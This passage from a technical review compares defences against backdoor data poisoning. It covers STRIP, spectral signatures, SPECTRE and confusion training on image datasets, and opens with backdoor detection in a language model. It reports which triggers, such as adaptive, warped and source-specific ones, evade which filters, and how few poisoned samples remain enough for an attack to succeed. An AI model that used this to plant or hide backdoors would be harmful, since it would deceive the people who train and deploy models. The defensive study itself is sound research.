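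Parekh trained the probe on examples correctly labelled "triggered" or "clean". A defender who had such examples could probably identify the trigger and search for it in the input text. Customers who use a model over the internet also rarely have access to its hidden states, but a probe on the model's final output scores worked just as well, so the lack of labels is the greater obstacle.

Tests that used no knowledge of the trigger failed. K-means had an AUROC of 0.086, and a score based on distance from the centre had an AUROC of 0.001. Triggered inputs almost always had lower distance scores than clean ones, but a defender without triggered examples could not know to reverse the score. A test modelled on STRIP gave the two groups scores of 1.32 and 1.04, which were too close to separate them reliably.

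The top singular direction was also unreliable. On a smaller model that answered true-or-false questions, it gave an AUROC of 0.992 when the backdoor was partly trained and 0.587 when it was fully trained. Parekh reports that by then the top direction matched the difference between the clean answers, so ordinary variation hid the poisoned samples, as gender did in the speech model.

Parekh also proves that a working backdoor in such a model leaves at least one triggered state that a flat boundary can separate from at least one clean state. This guarantee is weak, because a flat boundary can separate any two different points. The perfect separation of whole groups is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

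The most practical check in the study compares vocabulary vectors and does not use the reasoning. This backdoor changed the stored vector of one vocabulary entry, so a defender who has the original model's vocabulary vectors can look for an entry that has moved unusually far.

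## Cleaning a training set and retraining

Most of the tests described so far produce a score or an alarm for each sample. Anyone who wants to train on the data still has to decide which samples to delete, then check whether the retrained model is free of the backdoor. In the running example, the defender has 50,000 photographs, including 500 marked cars labelled "cat". Tran and colleagues designed spectral signatures to clean training sets like this one. STRIP and Februus check inputs to a finished model, so the defender has to adapt them before using them on training data.

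### Running STRIP and Grad-CAM on training images

The defender trains a network on all 50,000 images and then uses it to test the same images. Speed matters less than at run time because nobody is waiting for an answer. With 100 blends per image, STRIP requires the network to classify 5 million blends. Qi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over the data, or 10 million images in total. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so STRIP would add about a sixth to the computation for training.

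When STRIP is run on a training set, the main difference is that the network has already fitted the images being tested. It has been trained on each clean cat image 200 times with the label "cat", so it may classify a blend containing that image more confidently than a blend containing a new one. Clean training images would then have lower entropy than new images, and a threshold set on new images would flag too many clean training images. Qi and colleagues set STRIP's false rejection rate to 10%, and the actual rate was 9.5% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% to 11.6% on GTSRB. If they set the threshold on separate clean images, as these small deviations suggest, the effect was negligible on CIFAR-10 and slight on GTSRB.

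A defender could avoid the problem by splitting the data in half, training one network on each half, and testing each half with the network trained on the other half, because the backdoor carries over to unseen images and memorised details do not. But each network would learn from only about 250 marked cars. When Tran and colleagues used that many, the brown pixel worked on 83.30% of test cars, so about one marked car in six would fail to trigger the backdoor and would probably pass the test.

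STRIP needs trusted clean images mainly to set the threshold. If the defender took the blending images from the suspect set, about one blend in a hundred would contain a brown pixel from the second picture, which would barely change the average entropy. Without trusted images for the threshold, the defender could only sort the training images by entropy and delete a chosen share with the lowest values, which means guessing how many are poisoned.

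Grad-CAM also works on images the network has already fitted, because it uses the gradient of the class score before the network converts that score into a probability. The gradient of a probability near 1 would be close to zero. However, a network can learn a marked car's false label partly from the pixel and partly by memorising the picture's background, and the heat map may then highlight the background too.

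Qi and colleagues tested SentiNet on training images at a false rejection rate of 5%, but not Februus, which uses the same Grad-CAM heat maps. For patch triggers, they gave SentiNet the true location of the patch, so those results don't show whether Grad-CAM can find a patch in a training image.

### A repaired picture with a false label

At run time, removing the brown pixel is enough, because the user only needs the model to answer "car". In a training set, repainting the pixel leaves the attacker's label in place. Even if every image were repaired perfectly, 500 ordinary cars, about one in eleven of the cars in the set, would still be labelled "cat". *DataElixir* therefore also checks the labels.

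The repair could also create a new trigger. If the defender repaints only flagged images, the repainted spot appears in the middle of 500 mislabelled cars and almost nowhere else. A network could learn to associate any visible trace of the repainting with "cat", just as it could with the original pixel.

The defender therefore has to relabel the repaired images or drop them. Relabelling saves at most 500 images, or 1% of the set, and requires a network whose labels the defender trusts. Dropping them is simpler, but relabelling may be worthwhile if data are scarce or the attacker has poisoned a large share. Clean-label poison requires neither step, since a repaired picture of a cat with the label "cat" can stay in the set.

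The false label can also help with detection. Once the pixel is gone, the backdoored network should classify the marked car as a car, which contradicts its label. It should still classify a repaired image of a cat as a cat. The defender could flag every image whose prediction after the repair differs from its label, but repainting sometimes changes the prediction for a clean image too. If this happened to 5% of the clean images, the defender would discard about 2,500 of them.

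### How much clean data a filter discards

The following counts are calculated for the example, not measured. They assume that each method finds all 500 marked cars and that the user of spectral signatures or SPECTRE knows there are 500. The SPECTRE row follows Qi and colleagues' version, which deletes images only from the half of the classes that look most suspicious.

| Method | Images deleted | Clean images among them | Share of all clean images |
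|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, all ten classes | 7,500 | 7,000 | 14.1% |
| SPECTRE, five classes | 3,750 | 3,250 | 6.6% |
| Spectral signatures, "cat" only | 750 | 250 | 0.5% |
| Test with 1% false rejection | 995 | 495 | 1.0% |
| Test with 10% false rejection | 5,450 | 4,950 | 10.0% |

If spectral signatures misses some of the marked cars, it deletes clean images in their place, so 7,000 is the minimum.

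Qi and colleagues measured how deleting clean training images affects accuracy. Their spectral filter deleted 7,500 images (15.0%) from an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. The retrained network classified 91.3% of test images correctly, compared with 94.1% for a network trained on the full set, so the error rate rose by almost half.

The loss of accuracy depends on more than the number of images deleted. On the same clean data, STRIP deleted 10.3% of the images and accuracy fell to 92.8%, while confusion training deleted 2.2% and accuracy fell to 92.2%. That 2.2% was about 1,100 images, all from classes that looked suspicious. If most of them came from one class, that class would have lost a fifth of its examples.

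Spectral filtering deletes more of the training set as the amount of poison grows. With 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it deletes 15,000 images. With 2,500, the 1.5 rule would delete 3,750 per class, so Qi and colleagues capped the deletions at half of each class. In their test with 2,500 warped images, the filter discarded 48.0% of the clean data, and clean accuracy after retraining was 87.4%, compared with 93.0% without a defence.

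The filter also discards a larger share of the clean images when a dataset has many small classes. GTSRB has about 39,200 training images in 43 classes, or about 900 per class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter is set to delete almost 600 images from each class, and in the tests it discarded about 38% of the clean images.

### When the number of poisoned images is unknown

Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures and SPECTRE with the true poisoning rate as an input. A real defender has to guess the rate, and will leave poisoned images in the data if the guess is too low or delete clean ones if it is too high. Tests that set their threshold on trusted images, such as STRIP, avoid this guess. A defender can also look for the target class first, as SCAn does, and delete images only from that class.

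Tamang combines clustering with spectral scores for a similar purpose. One version of the rule flags an image only if it lies in the smaller of two clusters, that cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and the image's spectral score is in the top 10% of the class. A clean class that splits roughly in half loses nothing. But the 10% cutoff is still a guess about the amount of poison. In the example, the top 10% of the "cat" class is 545 images, just enough for 500 marked cars. With 1,000 marked cars, the top 10% would be about 590 images, so at least 410 marked cars would stay in the set.

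Three of the four defences that Zhao and Wressnegger compared with HARVEY split the data at a fixed ratio. HARVEY uses a probability threshold instead, so the number of images it flags can vary with the amount of poison.

A defender could also delete many images at first and then restore some of them. The defender would train a new network on the remaining images, use it to classify the deleted ones, and restore those whose given label it predicts. At 92% accuracy, this would recover about 6,400 of the 7,000 clean images, though probably fewer in practice because images with high scores tend to be unusual. The marked cars would stay out as long as the new network classified them as cars. If the first pass missed too many of them, the new network would still have the backdoor, and the marked cars that had been deleted would return to the set. Clean-label poison would also return, because its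 labels are correct.

For this reason, a person should look at the deleted "cat" images that the new network still classifies as cats. If cars with a brown pixel are among them, the backdoor has survived. The defender can test the retrained model this way without knowing the trigger in advance, as long as the filter caught at least some of the poison.

### How much missed poison matters

In Tran and colleagues' experiment with 250 marked images of planes, the filter missed 57, which did little harm, but the backdoor had been fairly weak before filtering. Its trigger was also a single pixel, which needs more poisoned samples than most triggers do. With Hayase and colleagues' striped trigger, 62 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed most of the time.

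The table compares this experiment with five by Qi and colleagues. For those five, the number of images left is calculated from the published detection rates. The frequency detector, like the one tested alongside TeCo, examines only the images. The "adaptive patch" comes from an attack designed to make poisoned features harder to separate from clean ones.

| Trigger and data set | Filter | Poisoned images | Left after filtering | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
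|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | Frequency detector | 150 | 14 | 93.5% | 33.7% |
| Blended, GTSRB | Activation clustering | 392 | 17 | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Adaptive patch, CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE | 150 | 33 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive patch, CIFAR-10 | Frequency detector | 150 | 52 | 100% | 98.5% |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 2,500 | 320 | 93.9% | 3.6% |

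Activation clustering found 95.6% of the images poisoned with the blended trigger on GTSRB, but the attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time with the 17 images it missed, which were 0.04% of the original training set. 320 warped images did almost no harm. Qi and colleagues note that the warp stops working at poisoning rates below 2%, or 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. A filter therefore has to catch nearly all the images with a blended trigger but can miss hundreds of warped ones.

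The two results for the adaptive patch show that a backdoor can return abruptly. The attack almost never succeeded with 33 images left, but almost always did with 52. The two filters also removed different images, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

A detection rate is hard to interpret on its own. Qi and colleagues count detection as successful if it finds more than 80% of the poisoned samples, and a defence as successful if the attack works less than 20% of the time after retraining. Against the blended trigger on GTSRB, activation clustering met the first standard but clearly failed the second.

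Averages can also mislead. Against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, clustering found an average of 65.6% of the poison over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Those figures fit two runs that found nearly all the poison and one that found none. The average attack success rate of 31.2% probably also combines two clean networks with one that still had a working backdoor.

### Side-by-side tests

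Qi and colleagues ran the detectors on the same poisoned data, which makes their results easier to compare than those from separate papers. They altered only the training data. For each attack, they trained a ResNet18 three times and tried to use the lowest poisoning rate that still worked well. Without a defence, the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages for CIFAR-10: the share of poisoned images found, the false rejection rate, and the attack success rate after retraining. All are averages rounded to whole numbers.

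| Trigger | Poisoned images | SentiNet | STRIP | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 150 | 100 / 5 / 1 | 100 / 10 / 1 | 100 / 4 / 1 | 100 / 2 / 1 | 100 / 2 / 1 | 100 / 1 / 1 |
| Patch (Trojan) | 150 | 100 / 5 / 2 | 100 / 11 / 2 | 18 / 5 / 100 | 100 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 2 / 2 |
| Blended | 150 | 2 / 5 / 91 | 14 / 10 / 89 | 92 / 4 / 7 | 93 / 0 / 7 | 100 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 2 / 2 |
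| Clean-label, patch | 150 | 2 / 5 / 100 | 100 / 10 / 1 | 59 / 4 / 54 | 100 / 2 / 1 | 100 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 1 / 1 |
| Clean-label, faint pattern | 1,000 | 34 / 5 / 81 | 98 / 10 / 10 | 99 / 29 / 1 | 98 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 13 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Sample-specific, visible | 150 | 100 / 5 / 5 | 100 / 10 / 5 | 68 / 4 / 60 | 96 / 0 / 10 | 100 / 2 / 5 | 100 / 1 / 4 |
| Sample-specific, faint | 1,000 | 10 / 5 / 35 | 67 / 10 / 34 | 95 / 29 / 1 | 92 / 0 / 1 | 93 / 9 / 2 | 100 / 1 / 1 |
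| Warp | 2,500 | 2 / 5 / 86 | 4 / 10 / 82 | 87 / 48 / 4 | 88 / 0 / 2 | 89 / 23 / 3 | 97 / 0 / 1 |
| Source-specific | 150 | 100 / 5 / 2 | 51 / 10 / 97 | 25 / 4 / 99 | 0 / 2 / 98 | 100 / 2 / 1 | 100 / 2 / 1 |
| Adaptive patch | 150 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 10 / 98 | 1 / 5 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 100 | 78 / 2 / 1 | 96 / 3 / 1 |
| Adaptive blended | 150 | 1 / 5 / 78 | 1 / 10 / 80 | 52 / 4 / 42 | 0 / 2 / 82 | 90 / 2 / 4 | 96 / 4 / 2 |

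STRIP reliably detects ordinary patches, even with only 150 poisoned images, because its score depends on how well the network has learned the trigger, not on how many images contain it. It is nearly useless against warps and blended triggers. The table also includes error rates for a source-specific trigger, which Gao and colleagues did not report. With a single source class, STRIP found 51% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 36% on GTSRB. This is better than the 10% expected from random flagging, but not enough to stop the attack.

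STRIP found almost all the visible sample-specific triggers, but in Do and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 it missed nearly all of theirs. How the attacker planted the backdoor may help explain the difference. An attacker who controls training can teach the network to ignore one image's trigger when it appears on another image, but altering the data alone may not teach it this.

Spectral signatures works best when there is a lot of poison, but then it also discards the most clean data. Of the eight attacks with 150 poisoned images, it found more than 90% of the poison in two and at most 68% in the other six. SCAn discards very little clean data, but it missed all the poison from the source-specific and adaptive triggers.

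SPECTRE cut the success rate of every attack in the table to under 5%, but it was much less reliable on GTSRB, where it missed all the poison from warps, both adaptive attacks and the source-specific trigger. Plain spectral signatures found 98.7% of the source-specific poison there, but also flagged a quarter of the clean images. A defender relying on the CIFAR-10 results would have chosen SPECTRE, the wrong method for this trigger.

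SentiNet's results for patches are inflated because it had the patch locations in advance. It found only about a tenth of the faint sample-specific triggers, yet the average attack success rate after retraining fell to 35%. The standard deviation of 55.7 points suggests that the model did not learn the backdoor in some of the retraining runs, so low success rates for this trigger are weak evidence that any filter works.

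The published results for activation clustering also contradict each other. One table gives a detection rate of zero for the Trojan patch, while another gives an attack success rate of 1.7% after retraining, compared with 99.9% without a defence. Either the detection rate or the 1.7% is probably wrong.

Confusion training was the only method that succeeded against every attack on both data sets. Its developers ran the comparison and gave it 2,000 trusted images. On CIFAR-10, it took 150 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 77 for spectral signatures. It did somewhat worse against an attack in which every class had its own target: it found 86.6% of the poison, and 5.7% of attacks still succeeded after retraining.

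Larger data sets don't seem to make the method worse. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and a poisoning rate of 1%, the method found at least 99.5% of the poison and discarded only 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues then trained a much larger network on the cleaned data. Its accuracy was about 81%, compared with about 67% for the ResNet18 used for cleaning, and none of the attacks succeeded. A defender can therefore clean the data with a small network and save most of the computation for the final model.

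Confusion training also worked on non-image data. On 600,000 descriptions of Windows programs, it found at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples and discarded 3% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that means deleting about 18,000 clean samples to remove about 6,000 poisoned ones. STRIP's image blending and Grad-CAM's heat maps have no direct counterpart for such data.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader comparison of 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four data sets and four types of network. After activation clustering or spectral filtering, attacks mostly became more successful as the poisoning rate rose, because the filters missed more poisoned samples. Against defences that fine-tune a finished model on clean data, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate, then fell sharply at high rates.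 Most defences handled simple patches well, but the blended trigger remained difficult on all four data sets.

The benchmark also found exceptions to the assumption behind HARVEY and anti-backdoor learning that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. With BadNets patches, the network sometimes learned the poisoned samples more slowly. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the small patch does not always survive the random changes made to images during training. In one clean-label attack, the 500 samples that anti-backdoor learning isolated were all clean at a poisoning rate of 5% and all poisoned at 10%.

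One of the benchmark's summary measures hides the cost of filtering. The defence effectiveness rate is

DER = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where negative drops count as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Applied to the warp results above, the formula gives spectral signatures 0.92 and SCAn 0.96. The scores are close, although spectral signatures discarded nearly half of the clean images and lost 5.6 points of accuracy, while SCAn lost 0.3.

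Results for the same method differ between papers. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing detector, reports that spectral signatures removed less than 30% of the poisoned images in GTSRB. In Qi and colleagues' tests on the same data set, the method removed between 43% and 99%. Part of the difference may come from how many images each version of the filter deleted.

More recent comparisons are inconclusive. Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY only with other defences that need no clean data, and mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. Qi and colleagues used a rate of 0.3% for most of their CIFAR-10 attacks. At that rate, even if the half of the data that HARVEY starts from contained all 150 poisoned images, they would make up only 0.6% of it, which may be too few for a network to learn the backdoor.
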